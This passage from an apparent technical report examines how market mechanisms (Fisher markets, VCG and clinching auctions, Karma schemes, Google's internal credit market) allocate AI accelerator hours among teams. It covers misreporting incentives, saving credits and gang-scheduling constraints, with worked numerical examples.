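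Cash does not produce the most valuable allocation either. An old hour is worth \$1 to Team B and \$0.50 to Team A, but Team B has no money left after buying the new chips. Its bidding factor is 0.25, so it bids \$0.25 for an old hour and Team A gets it.

The two markets differ here because the budgets are large relative to the value of the work. If each team had \$75 or less, Team A would find it worthwhile to spend every dollar, and the cash market would divide the chips exactly as the credit market does. In general, quasi-linear users behave like Fisher users when they all spend their full budgets.

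The cash allocation is the same one the credit market reached earlier, when the administrator doubled Team B's budget. *Competitive Equilibrium in Labor Economies through the Lens of Goods and Chores* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for a related market: under standard assumptions, any Pareto-optimal allocation is an equilibrium for some distribution of money. But the administrator has to know that Team B's work is worth more, and can't learn this from the credit market. Team A's purchases show that it values a new hour at twice an old one, but not how much either is worth compared with something outside the cluster.

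### Whose dollars

Dollar values reflect a team's funding as well as the importance of its work. Team A may value a unit of work at \$0.50 because the work is unimportant or the team is poorly funded. If a donor's interest in its field lets Team A justify \$0.70 a unit, it will spend its whole \$100. Prices return to \$1.33 and \$0.67, and Team A gets its 25 new hours back, although its research has not changed.

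Garg, Hoefer and Mehlhorn (2017) point out in *Approximating the Nash Social Welfare with Budget-Additive Valuations* that maximising the sum of values tends to give everything to the users with the highest values, which can be very unfair. Nash welfare avoids this because it doesn't depend on the units of utility, but for the same reason it doesn't account for real differences in importance unless someone builds them into the budgets.

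How much Team A loses in the cash market depends on whether unspent cash counts as part of its gain. Its work falls from 150 units to 100, and a fixed half of each kind of chip would have let it do 150. That half would cost \$75 at market prices, and Team A values \$75 of work and \$25 in cash no more than the \$50 of work and \$50 in cash it ends up with. The sharing incentive therefore holds if the team would also have to pay for the fixed half. A researcher who used to get that half free will reasonably see the change as a loss.

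### Satiation and stranded credits

Fisher users can also have credits left, if they run out of uses for the goods. Suppose a cluster has 100 hours on one kind of chip, and Teams C and D hold 100 credits each. Team C can use only 20 hours, while Team D can use any number. If Team C buys only what it needs, the price must satisfy

$$20 + \frac{100}{p} = 100,$$

so an hour costs 1.25 credits. Team D gets 80 hours. Team C spends 25 credits and has 75 stranded.

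Google's internal market also gives each team the smaller of what it needs and what its bid can buy, $\min(d_i, b_i/p)$. Sivan and colleagues set the price for shared chips at the lowest level that keeps total demand within supply. If Team D needed only 70 hours, total demand would be 90 hours even at a price of zero. That is within supply, so the price would be zero and all 200 credits would go unspent.

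A second outcome meets the definition of a Fisher equilibrium. At 2 credits an hour, Team C can spend all its credits on 50 hours, though it can use only 20. No other bundle would be better for it. Team D gets the other 50 hours and the market clears, but 30 hours go to waste.

As in the earlier example, satiation breaks the efficiency guarantee. If Team C is thrifty, meaning it always buys the cheapest of its best bundles, the proof of Pareto efficiency works with each user's actual spending in place of its budget. The sharing incentive and envy-freeness hold in both outcomes, because Teams C and D can each afford half the supply and each other's bundle.

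However, Team C has no reason to choose the cheaper bundle. Even a slight benefit from holding extra chips, such as rerunning a failed job at once, would make it buy 50 hours, and Team D would lose 30. Sivan and colleagues want a market to avoid this "use-it-or-lose-it" behaviour by giving teams a reason to release chips they hardly need. Letting teams save credits for later does this.

Equilibrium prices are sometimes easy to compute even when users can be satiated. Cole and colleagues extend the Eisenberg–Gale program to users who each have one limit on their total utility, spend as little as possible to reach it, and keep the rest of their budget. An inference team with a fixed number of customer requests might fit this description. When utility below the limit is linear, standard methods solve the extended program in polynomial time. A separate limit on each kind of chip leads to the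 markets of Deligkas and colleagues, where computing an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so an operator has good reason to ask a team how much total work it needs done rather than how many hours it wants on each chip.

### What to do with the leftovers

The simplest rule is to require thrift. Garg, Hoefer and Mehlhorn split this rule into two conditions. A user buys only the goods that give it the most value per credit, and it stops buying when it reaches its limit. A scheduler that knows each team's needs can enforce both conditions. If the scheduler relies on the teams' own reports, a team that overstates its needs can still take chips it won't use.

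*Fair Allocation Without Trade* handles satiation by adding imaginary resources to the calculation. Its users need resources in fixed proportions, up to a limit. For each satiable user, the paper adds a resource that only that user wants, in just the amount that goes with its full request. In the example, Team C would spend 25 credits on its 20 hours and 75 on the imaginary resource. Every credit is then spent, so the usual theorems apply. When the operator deletes the imaginary resources, the real allocation is still fair in the paper's sense, meaning that every user gets either its full request or at least its entitled share of some resource that has run out.

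Another proposal is to give the surplus as a dividend to users who can spend it. In the one-good case, if the operator moved Team C's 75 spare credits to Team D, the price would rise to 2 credits an hour and Team C could no longer afford its 20 hours. The right dividend is 60 credits. Team C then has 40, which buys exactly 20 hours at 2 credits an hour, and Team D has 160, which buys 80. Both teams spend all their credits, but the division of chips is the same as before. With one good, a dividend can change the division only if several unsatiated teams receive shares of it that aren't proportional to their budgets.

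Satiation causes more problems when teams contribute their own chips and each team's budget is the value of what it contributes. *Stronger core results with multidimensional prices* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 1979 example by Hylland and Zeckhauser in which no equilibrium exists. In cluster terms, three teams each contribute a third of 100 hours on new chips and 200 hours on old chips, and each can use at most 100 hours. Two teams get twice as much done on new chips as on old ones, and the third can use only old chips.

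No prices clear this market. If new hours cost no more than old ones, the first two teams can each afford 100 new hours, and together they want 200. If new hours cost more, the third team can swap its new hours for the old ones it needs and have money left. The three budgets together equal the value of the whole supply, so if any money is left unspent, some hours go unsold at a positive price.

In a Fisher market, the administrator issues the budgets, so their total can exceed the value of the chips and the problem doesn't arise. When users contribute the goods, Braverman and colleagues combine dividends with prices in several currencies. Each currency is worth infinitely more than the next, so anyone with some of the first can get unlimited amounts of the others. Such an equilibrium always exists, and in it no group of users can do better by trading among themselves, either with the goods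 they received or with the goods they brought.

### Truthful auctions and hard budgets

Instead of posting prices, an operator could ask users what compute is worth to them and set charges that give them no reason to lie. The standard method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each user for the loss that its bid causes the others. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) uses VCG to sell earlier service to users of a language model when requests arrive faster than a server can process them.

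Let $V_i(a)$ be user $i$'s true value for allocation $a$, and $W_{-i}(a)$ the total value that the others report for it. Let $h_i$ be the highest total that the others could have got if user $i$ had bid zero. The user pays $h_i - W_{-i}(a)$, so its value minus its payment is

$$V_i(a) + W_{-i}(a) - h_i.$$

The user's bid doesn't affect $h_i$. The auction maximises the sum of the reported values, so if the user reports $V_i$ honestly, the auction maximises the sum the user cares about.

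The argument subtracts the payment from the value, and this makes sense only for a quasi-linear user. Consider a VCG auction for a single block of chips, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A team with 100 credits and no other use for them would rather win at any price up to 100 than lose, so it bids 100 whether the block is vital or barely useful. Every other team with 100 credits does the same. The block goes to the team with the largest budget, and the operator learns nothing about value from the bids.

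Users who pay cash can also lose by bidding honestly if they have a budget limit. Suppose faster service is worth \$6 to a customer in the morning and \$10 in the evening, and costs \$5 each time. With a budget of \$8, an honest bidder buys it in the morning, gains \$1, and then can't afford an evening purchase that would have gained it \$5. Harris and colleagues therefore add a program that scales a user's bids down when it is spending too fast and up when it is spending too slowly. Requests can then be served in the wrong order if some users' bids are scaled down more than others'. In simulations with randomly generated values, the total value was about 10 per cent lower on average than in a single auction without budgets.

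*Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (2009) notes that no truthful auction can maximise total value when bidders have budget limits, so researchers aim for Pareto efficiency instead. Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan proved that no truthful auction can guarantee even this for identical goods when values and budgets are both private, as *Combinatorial Auctions with Budgets* (2010) recounts. The 2009 paper gets around their result for a single divisible good by adding randomness.

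When budgets are public, an ascending "clinching" auction is truthful and Pareto efficient for identical goods. As the price rises, a bidder secures units at the current price once the other bidders no longer want the whole supply. A cluster operator knows the budgets because it issues them, but it may not know which kinds of chip each team can use. *Combinatorial Auctions with Budgets* shows that if the set of goods each bidder wants is also private, no truthful auction is Pareto efficient, even with public budgets. In settings where the clinching auction is truthful and Pareto efficient, it is the only auction that is both. *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (2013) describes this as a drawback, because a designer who also cares about fairness or revenue has no room to adjust the auction.

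### What money is worth to AI users

An employee with a compute allowance is close to a Fisher user. Cole and Tao (2018), in *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency*, observe that large organisations often treat budgets as money to be spent in full, so whoever spends them has no use for what is left. An AI agent with an allowance fits the same description if its instructions reward only finished work. If the instructions also tell it to economise, it will hold back credits when a task isn't worth the price, much as a quasi-linear user would. Either kind of user might still save credits for later if the cluster allows it.

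A firm that pays cash under a spending cap is quasi-linear until it reaches the cap. A startup that could profitably use far more compute than it can afford will spend up to the cap every month and buy as a Fisher user would, so the choice between the two models makes little difference. The choice matters much more for a well-funded firm with few good uses for compute, which would leave much of a cash budget unspent but use up an allowance of credits. A team inside a company is like a firm that pays cash if its compute bill comes out of the same budget as its salaries.

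Other users can spend their budget on an outside cloud. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, model a seller of language-model inference whose buyers differ in willingness to pay, number of tasks and tolerance for delay. In their model, the seller's most profitable price per task does not depend on how many tasks a buyer has, which helps explain flat prices per token. A buyer can then treat outside compute as one more good in the market, with a fixed price and practically unlimited supply.

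Teams A and B again have \$100 each, but they can now spend it either on the cluster or with an outside provider that rents the same new chips at \$1.20 an hour. Unspent money is worthless to them. The outside offer brings the cluster's price for new hours down from \$1.33 to \$1.20, and the price of old hours falls to \$0.60. Team B gets about 83 new hours. Team A gets all the old hours and about 33 new ones. Together they want about 17 more new hours than the cluster has, and they buy those outside for \$20. Team A does 167 units of work instead of 150, and Team B does 333 instead of 300. If the budgets were credits that only the cluster accepted, the outside price would not limit the cluster's prices, and Team A would again do 150 units and Team B 300.

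## Theory: misreporting, saving and repeated spending

To compute equilibrium prices, an operator has to know how much each team gets out of each kind of chip, but often only the team knows this. The Fisher market is not strategy-proof, which means that a team can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences.

### A profitable lie

In the two-team cluster, where each team holds 100 credits, a new chip does twice as much work per hour as an old one for Team A and four times as much for Team B. Suppose Team A reports a speed-up of 3.9 to the operator instead of its true 2.

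Team A now appears willing to buy both kinds of chip only when a new hour costs 3.9 times as much as an old one, so the operator sets prices at that ratio. New hours rise from 1.33 credits to 1.59, and old ones fall from 0.67 to 0.41. Team B still buys only new hours, but its credits now buy 63 instead of 75. Team A gets the other 37 and all the old hours.

| Speed-up that Team A claims | Price: new, old | Team A: new, old hours | Team A: true work | Team B: new, old hours | Team B: work |
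|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the truth) | 1.33, 0.67 | 25, 100 | 150 | 75, 0 | 300 |
| 3 | 1.50, 0.50 | 33, 100 | 167 | 67, 0 | 267 |
| 3.9 | 1.59, 0.41 | 37, 100 | 174 | 63, 0 | 251 |
| 5 | 1.60, 0.40 | 62.5, 0 | 125 | 37.5, 100 | 250 |

The lie leaves Team B with barely more than the 250 units that a fixed half of the cluster would give it, and total output drops from 450 units to about 426. Lying is also risky for Team A. If it claims more than Team B's true speed-up of 4, the operator sells it only new hours and its output falls to 125 units, so it needs a fairly good idea of Team B's preferences before it lies. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money*, plot the gain for two users with exactly these preferences and find that it peaks at 17 per cent. Team B cannot gain by lying here, because any claim above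 2 leaves the prices unchanged and a claim below 2 gets it old hours that it hardly wants.

Teams can still manipulate prices when the market collects bids instead of stated preferences. Under proportional response, Team A can bid 59 credits on new chips and 41 on old ones in every round, and prices settle at the same levels as under its false claim.

### How much a lie can gain

The incentive ratio is the largest factor by which a user can increase its utility by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay the same. *Incentive ratio* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) gives upper limits on it for three kinds of users. The ratio is at most 2 when goods are gross substitutes, below 2 when users need goods in fixed proportions, and at most $e^{1/e}$, about 1.445, for Cobb–Douglas users.

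The proof for gross substitutes values all goods at the prices that honest reports would produce. A lie raises some prices and lowers others. The liar spends at most its whole budget on the goods whose prices rose, so its holding of them is worth no more than one budget at honest prices. Other users spend at least as much as before on the goods whose prices fell, so the liar's holding of those goods is worth no more than before at honest prices. The liar therefore gains at most what one extra budget would buy at honest prices. With diminishing returns, that extra budget adds at most as much utility as the liar gets by being honest, so lying can at most double the liar's utility.

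If utilities are also homogeneous, the bound tightens to 2 minus the user's share of all the credits. Team A holds half the credits, so no lie could raise its output by more than 50 per cent, and the best lie raises it by about 17 per cent.

Small users can come much closer to doubling their output by misreporting. Suppose a cluster has 100 hours on old chips and 100 on new ones, and a small team holds 20 of the 200 credits. A large team holds the rest. An hour on a new chip is worth nine old hours to the small team and 99 to the large one. If both report honestly, old hours cost 0.20 credits each, and the small team buys all of them and does 100 units of work. If it instead claims that a new hour is worth just under 99 old ones, the price of an old hour falls to about 0.02 credits. The small team can then buy all the old hours and spend its remaining 18 credits on about 9.1 new hours, which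 raises its output to about 182 units.

Such extreme preferences may be rare. Chen and colleagues also drew values and budgets at random for markets with 10 to 30 users and 10 to 100 goods, and tried 1,000 random lies in each. The most any lie gained was 15 per cent, and in some cases no lie helped. These figures probably understate what a determined user could gain, because a user that works out its best lie would do better than one guessing at random among up to 100 goods.

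The bound no longer holds when users need some hours much more than others. Suppose Team E has 80 credits, and its first 90 hours on new chips are worth ten times as much to it as any other hour. Team F has 20 credits and gets the same work from either kind of chip. The cluster has 100 hours of each. If both teams report honestly, every hour costs half a credit and Team F gets 40 hours. If Team F claims that a new hour is worth nine old ones, new hours rise to 0.90 credits and old ones fall to 0.10. Team E then spends all its credits on new hours for its urgent work and buys no old ones. Team F gets all 100 old hours and 11 new ones, nearly three times its honest share, while Team E loses about 8 per cent of its output. This example adapts one by Chen and colleagues, in which the liar's gain grows without limit as its budget shrinks. The team with the customer-facing service in the earlier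 theory has preferences like Team E's.

### Large markets and coalitions

A market with many users leaves less to gain from misreporting when each user buys only a small share of every good. Chen, Deng and Zhang, who introduced the incentive ratio in 2011, found that for users who need goods in fixed proportions, the worst case is no better in a large market than in a small one. *Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2016) shows that the bound on a user's gain decreases linearly as the largest share it buys of any one good decreases, and that the possible gain vanishes as that share goes to zero. The small team in the example above held a tenth of the credits, but it bought every old hour. A cluster that prices many combinations of chip and location separately therefore gives more teams influence over some price, even if no team has a large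 budget.

Cole and Tao study how much efficiency a market loses when everyone reports strategically. They measure market size as total credits divided by the largest budget, which is 2 for the two-team cluster. With homogeneous gross-substitutes utilities, the loss of Nash welfare goes to zero as market size grows. Losses can be much larger in small markets. Brânzei, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *The Fisher Market Game*, show that for linear, Cobb–Douglas and fixed-proportion utilities, there is always a set of reports from which no user gains by deviating alone. For linear utilities, total output under such reports can fall short of the maximum by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of users. Cole and Tao consider that comparison too demanding, because there may be no prices that produce the allocation with the highest total output.

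Users can also misreport together. With equal budgets, *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (2025) proves that the members of a coalition cannot all more than double their utility, however large the coalition, but that one member of a coalition of $c$ users may gain a factor of up to $c+1$. Nine teams could in principle raise a tenth team's output elevenfold by lying on its behalf. The bound by Chen and colleagues for coalitions is much tighter when the members buy little. It limits the gain to a factor of $1/(1-m)$, where $m$ is the coalition's largest share of any good, so a coalition that never buys more than a tenth of any good can gain at most 11 per cent.

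All these limits depend on the administrator issuing the budgets. If teams bring their own chips and spend what those chips sell for, misreporting can also destroy the value of another team's contribution. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) proves that the gain from misreporting then has no upper limit for fixed-proportion users or for Cobb–Douglas users. This is a reason to give contributing teams a fixed number of credits rather than a budget that changes with the price of their chips.

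### Rules that remove the incentive to lie

Without payments, no strategy-proof rule can maximise Nash welfare. Zeng and colleagues also report a 2013 result that, with many goods, no such rule can guarantee every one of $n$ users more than a fraction $(n+1)/2n$ of its equal-budget outcome. This fraction is three quarters for two users and approaches half as the number of users grows.

The leading strategy-proof rule of this type, partial allocation, starts from the equal-budget equilibrium and withholds part of each user's bundle. The part a user keeps depends on how much its presence costs the others. In the two-team example, Team B does 300 units of work in equilibrium and would do 500 if it had the cluster to itself, so Team A keeps 300/500 of its bundle, or 60 per cent. Team A's final output is therefore

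$$u_A \times \frac{u_B}{500}.$$

Team A's report cannot change the 500, and the Eisenberg–Gale program maximises $u_A \times u_B$ when the reports are honest, so Team A has no reason to lie. The same argument is behind the VCG auction, which uses sums instead of products and payments instead of withheld chips.

Under partial allocation, Team A ends up with only 90 units and Team B with 150, whereas a fixed half of the cluster each would have given them 150 and 250. Team B keeps half of its bundle because Team A could do 300 units alone and does 150 in equilibrium. Partial allocation guarantees each user only $1/e$ of its equilibrium utility, about 37 per cent. Zeng and colleagues therefore train a neural network on samples of users' preferences to find intermediate rules, which withhold less but leave a small gain from lying.

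Dominant resource fairness wastes much less. Ghodsi and colleagues proposed it for users whose tasks need several resources in fixed proportions, in the 2011 paper that also describes the infinite loops. A user's dominant resource is the one its tasks use the most of, as a fraction of the cluster's supply. The rule gives every user the same fraction of their dominant resource, and makes that fraction as large as the supplies allow.

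Their example has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of User 1's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, so memory is its dominant resource. Each of User 2's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, so processors are its dominant resource. Dominant resource fairness gives each user two thirds of their dominant resource, so User 1 runs 3 tasks, User 2 runs 2, and 4 gigabytes go unused. An equal-budget market uses all of both resources. User 1 gets 91 per cent of the memory and runs 4.1 tasks, while User 2 gets 55 per cent of the processors and runs 1.6.

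User 2 can gain in the market by falsely claiming that its tasks need 2 gigabytes each. Memory then looks scarcer, so User 1 runs fewer tasks and gives up processors to User 2, who ends up with 60 per cent of all processors and runs 1.8 tasks. Under dominant resource fairness, the same claim gains User 2 nothing, because processors are still its dominant resource and the users' equal shares of their dominant resources don't change. If User 2 claimed to need more processors, it would run fewer tasks and hold processors it couldn't use.

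Bonald and Roberts (2014), in *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance*, nevertheless prefer proportional fairness, which for these users is the same as the equal-budget market. Using analysis and simulation, they argue that strategy-proofness matters little when jobs arrive and finish at random, because a lie that helps a user against one mix of jobs may not help against the next. Their argument is weaker for a few large teams whose needs stay the same for months, since these teams have time to learn which lies help them.

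Dominant resource fairness has a more basic limitation for AI chips. When accelerators are every job's dominant resource, it splits them equally. It also assumes that users need resources in fixed proportions, so it cannot reward a team for taking old chips in place of new ones. That exchange produced all of the gain in the two-team example.

### Splitting into many accounts

When every account receives the same budget, users can also misreport by opening extra accounts. Suppose ten teams share a cluster with one kind of chip, and each account receives 100 credits. If one team opens five accounts while the others keep one each, it holds 5 of the 14 budgets and gets 36 per cent of the hours instead of 10, while each of the other teams drops to 7 per cent. Extra accounts also help under max-min fairness or dominant resource fairness if the operator allocates by account instead of by user. Similarly,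 if the scheduler gives each job its own budget, a user can gain by splitting one job into several.

The remedy is to attach the budget to a person or team and let the holder divide it among any number of accounts. Suppose a team with budget $B$ opens $k$ accounts with $B/k$ credits each and the same homogeneous preferences. Dividing the team's bundle equally among the accounts makes their terms in the Eisenberg–Gale objective add up to

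$$k \cdot \frac{B}{k} \log u\!\left(\frac{x}{k}\right) = B \log u(x) - B \log k.$$

The last term is a constant, so the program gives the same allocation as for a single account. Accounts with different reports could still act as a coalition, but they cannot create purchasing power.

AI agents make the problem more pressing, because one user can launch a thousand copies of an agent more easily than open a thousand accounts by hand. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) proposes that users' agents start with equal budgets. This gives users equal purchasing power only if each user has one budget, however many agents draw on it. A company can enforce this rule because it knows its employees, but a public service with open sign-up needs a way to tell when two accounts belong to the same person.

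### Saving credits for when they matter

So far, each user has spent its budget once. If credits last for several periods, a user also chooses when to spend them. Let an hour in period $t$ be worth $v_t$ to a team and cost $p_t$. The team does best by ranking the periods by $v_t/p_t$ and spending from the highest down until its credits run out. The ratio at which they run out, $\lambda$, is the value of its last credit. A saved credit is then worth about $\lambda$ units of work, instead of nothing as in the one-period case.

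Suppose an hour costs 1 credit in an ordinary week and 2 credits in the week before a conference deadline. A team whose hours are worth three times as much before the deadline gets 1.5 times as much value per credit by waiting, so it saves. A team whose hours are worth 1.5 times as much before the deadline would get 0.75 times as much value per credit by waiting, so it spends its credits in ordinary weeks. Both teams can make this choice without telling the operator how urgent their work is.

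Saving also makes the decision harder for the team, which has to estimate $\lambda$ without knowing future prices. *To Spend or to Gain* (Berriaud, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bidder in an ordinary auction knows what its money is worth elsewhere, while a bidder with credits has to learn what a credit is worth and how to spend it at the same time. The paper gives an automatic strategy that adjusts its estimate after each round.

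### What a user can secure against anyone

The equilibrium guarantees assume that users take prices as given. Other researchers study what a user can secure even if all the other users conspire against it. In *Online Resource Sharing*, Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025) consider laboratories that share a computer cluster, which only one of them can use at a time. A laboratory with a fair share $\alpha$ receives $\alpha T$ credits for $T$ rounds. In each round, the highest bidder gets the cluster and pays its bid. The benchmark is the laboratory's ideal utility, which is what it would get from using the cluster in its best $\alpha T$ rounds.

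A simple strategy secures about half of that. Suppose four laboratories have equal shares of 1,000 rounds and so hold 250 credits each. One of them bids 2 credits in each of its best 250 rounds and nothing in the others. Its three rivals hold 750 credits in total, so they can outbid it at 2 credits or more in at most 375 rounds. They don't know which rounds are its best, so on average they block at most 37.5 per cent of those. The laboratory could win about 156 of its 250 best rounds, but it has enough credits for only 125, which is half of the 250.

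Rivals who know that the laboratory always bids 2 credits know exactly how much to bid to beat it. Lin and colleagues therefore have the laboratory draw its bid at random between 0 and about 2.41 credits in each of its best rounds. This secures $2-\sqrt{2}$, about 59 per cent, of the ideal utility over a long horizon. No rule of any kind can guarantee all users more than $1-1/e$, about 63 per cent. This is because, if many laboratories each need the cluster at random in a small fraction of rounds, nobody needs it in about 37 per cent of all rounds, while in others several need it at once.

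These percentages look low beside the sharing incentive because they are measured against a harsher benchmark. If ten laboratories each need the cluster in a random tenth of the rounds, taking turns gives each of them only a tenth of its ideal utility. A laboratory whose need never changes can secure its fixed share by bidding 1 credit in every round. Its rivals have only $(1-\alpha)T$ credits and must pay at least 1 for each round they take, which leaves the laboratory $\alpha T$ rounds.

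Lin and colleagues assume that a laboratory uses the cluster for one round at a time. Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos (2023), in *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources*, treat requests that last for several rounds and are worth nothing unless the user gets all of them. Without further rules, a user could reserve the resource for a long time at a very low price in a quiet round and block urgent work that comes up later. They therefore set a minimum price of $r$ credits a round for any reservation longer than one round. With this rule, a user can secure a fraction

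$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{r},\ 1-\frac{1}{r}\right\}$$

of its ideal utility. The first term is how far its own credits go at the minimum price, and the second is the fraction of rounds that its rivals cannot afford to block. The best choice is $r = 2$, which secures half. No rule without money can guarantee everyone more than half when requests can be long. The same guarantee holds with several identical items, as long as each user wants only one at a time.

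Neither result requires users to be price-takers or relies on forecasts of other users' behaviour. Both assume that a user's needs in one round are independent of its needs in the last, which doesn't hold for a team working towards a deadline for six weeks. Banerjee and colleagues also assume that a request is lost unless the resource is free at once, and that nobody can interrupt a job once it has started. Most training jobs are easier to accommodate because they can wait and can resume from saved progress. In both models each user either gets an item or doesn't, so a team that would like 500 chips but could use 200 can't work out from either result how many it can secure.

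### Karma

In some schemes, users earn credits by letting others go first. Two of these schemes are called Karma, and the price of a chip can change in only one of them.

Midhul Vuppalapati and colleagues introduced the Karma scheduler in 2023. In each round, users report how many units they need. They start with some credits and earn more in proportion to their shares. A unit always costs one credit, and when requests exceed supply, the users who have received the least so far get priority. If every unit is worth the same to every user in every round, the allocation is Pareto efficient and, in each round, as fair as possible given the earlier rounds. According to Sivan and colleagues, users have a reason to request only units they value, because requesting more lowers their priority.

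Karma auctions let the price vary. In the motorway example of Elokda and colleagues, the highest bidders get the priority lanes, and their payments go back to all drivers in equal shares. The total number of credits stays constant, so the scheme can run indefinitely without an administrator issuing more. Elokda and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, its equilibrium maximises long-run Nash welfare, which is the objective of the Eisenberg–Gale program applied to users' average outcomes over time.

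Returning the payments gives users a new reason to misreport. Suppose ten users bid for three places, and each winner pays the highest losing bid. At a price of 2 credits, the winners pay 6 in total and every user, winner or loser, gets 0.6 back. If the user with the highest losing bid raises it by 1 credit and still loses, the winners pay 3 credits more in total and that user gets another 0.3. Berriaud and colleagues prove that their bidding strategy is still close to optimal for everyone when many such auctions run in parallel and any two users rarely meet in the same one. A cluster with a few large teams is far from meeting those conditions.

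### The theorems behind Google's market

Sivan and colleagues prove four theorems that compare markets like Google's with chip-hour schemes such as the Karma scheduler. In their model, $s$ identical chips are available in each of $T$ rounds. Team $i$ wants up to $d_t[i]$ chips in round $t$ and values each at $v_t[i]$. It starts with $T w_i$ credits, where the weights $w_i$ add up to $s$, so there is one credit for every chip in every round. In each round a team states how many chips it wants, how much it will spend and the highest price it will pay, and the market charges the highest price at which all the chips sell.

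**Fairness of chip-hour schemes.** No chip-hour scheme can guarantee a team more than $1/n$ of its fair share of chips when there are $n$ teams, even if all chips are equally valuable. Suppose ten teams share ten chips for ten rounds. Team 1 needs chips only in the first round, and the others want all ten in every round. All ten requests are identical in round one, so the scheduler gives each team one chip. Team 1 has no use for chips after that, so it ends up with one, although its fair share over the ten rounds is ten.

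In the market, Team 1 spends all ten of its credits in the first round and buys all ten chips at 1 credit each. The other teams spend nothing in that round, because if any of them did, chips would be cheaper later. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the market's users know what is coming and the scheduler has no such information. But the market also does fairly well when its users don't know. If the other nine teams each spend 1 credit per round, the first-round price is 1.9 credits and Team 1 gets 5.3 chips, which is about half of its fair share but five times what the scheduler gives it.

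**Efficiency of chip-hour schemes.** Chip-hour schemes can also waste chips once values take two levels, high and low. The two-round example from the start of the report, in which two teams have urgent work in different rounds, proves this for honest teams. Now suppose teams report strategically and share two chips over two rounds. Team 1 values a chip at 0.4 in round one, when Team 2 has no use for one, and both value a chip at 1 in round two. If Team 1 uses both chips in round one, the Karma scheduler puts Team 2 ahead of it in round two, and Team 1 gets a total value of 0.8. If it asks for nothing in round one, it gets one chip in round two and a total value of 1. Team 1 therefore asks for nothing, and both chips sit idle in round one.

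With two credits each and clearing prices, a chip costs about 0.57 credits in the first round and 1.43 in the second. Team 1 buys both early chips and 0.6 of a later one, Team 2 buys the other 1.4, and both teams get a value of 1.4 instead of 1. This outcome assumes that Team 1 takes the price as given. But Team 1 is the only bidder in the first round, so it could offer almost nothing for the two chips, keep its credits, and get one chip in the second round as well. Its value would then rise to 1.8, and Team 2's would fall back to 1. Both outcomes use every chip, but Team 2 gains from the market only if Team 1 doesn't use its influence over the price.

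**Efficiency of the market.** The market's allocation is Pareto efficient for any pattern of values, however much prices vary. The proof is the one for Fisher markets, with each round treated as a separate good. It assumes that every team chooses the best possible spending plan at the actual prices, which requires good forecasts, and that every team has some use for more chips. Sivan and colleagues justify the second assumption by the scarcity of chips, and also assume that teams together want at least the whole supply in every round. These assumptions about demand are reasonable for Google's training chips, but may not hold for a team that serves a fixed number of customer requests or a cluster that empties at weekends.

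**Fairness of the market.** If a team pays on average at most $f$ times the overall average price, it gets at least $1/f$ of its fair share of chips. There are as many credits as chips, so the overall average price is 1 and a budget of $T w_i$ credits buys at least $T w_i / f$ chips. A team that needs chips mainly before deadlines, when they cost 1.5 credits, gets at least two thirds of its share. Sivan and colleagues observed at Google that the average price per chip varied much less between teams than prices varied over time, and they see no reason why one team's requests should coincide with high prices. But teams in the same field share deadlines, so whole groups of them may pay more than average.

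This theorem's guarantee covers the number of chips a team gets, not their value to the team. Two thirds of a fair share before a deadline may be worth more than a full share spread evenly over the year, and a team could also get its full number of chips in weeks when it has little to run. The sharing incentive, which also holds in this model, is a better guarantee for a team that plans well, because it is based on how much the team itself values its chips. But the guarantee on the number of chips protects even a team that forecasts badly, as long as everyone spends all their credits by the end, because its proof uses only arithmetic with budgets and average prices.

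## Measurements: how training jobs depart from the model

The theorems about Google's market assume that a team can use any number of chips up to its limit and that each chip adds the same value. Large training jobs violate this assumption and fit most of the others poorly. Some of these departures leave a market with no equilibrium, while others only make the prices harder to compute.

### Chips that work only as a set

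A large training job usually runs several copies of the model, each on its own group of chips and with its own part of the data. The copies combine their results after every step, so one missing group makes all the others wait. Schedulers therefore use gang scheduling, starting a job only when all the chips it needs are free.

The location of the chips also matters. *COMPASS-ABS* (Zhou and Wu, 2026) describes jobs in which each group of GPUs must be in a single server, usually one with eight GPUs. If three servers have 3, 5 and 2 GPUs free, a job that needs two groups of four cannot start, even though ten GPUs are idle.

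The network limits bigger jobs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, analyse six months of records from an Alibaba cluster with 155,410 GPUs and 81 departments. The records exclude the pre-training of the largest models, which usually runs on separate clusters. GPUs under the same network switch exchange training results 27 per cent faster than GPUs under different switches, so users often request a single switch for large jobs. The researchers counted how many jobs of 128 or 256 GPUs the cluster could have accepted with and without that condition.

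| GPU type | 128-GPU jobs: any location | 128-GPU jobs: one switch | 256-GPU jobs: any location | 256-GPU jobs: one switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| L20 | 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| H20 | 32 | 17 | 15 | 4 |
| XPU-A (not made by Nvidia) | 87 | 77 | 42 | 31 |

At least 1,024 A100s were free, but no single switch had 128 of them. A market that sells A100 hours as a single good would sell a team 128 chips spread across switches, which its job cannot use. The operator can sell each switch's chips as a separate good, but then a large team has more influence over each price. *RingStitch* (2026) describes a similar problem on clusters of Google's TPU chips, where a job may have to fit inside one rack or take whole racks, so jobs that need more than one rack cannot use the free chips in partly used racks.

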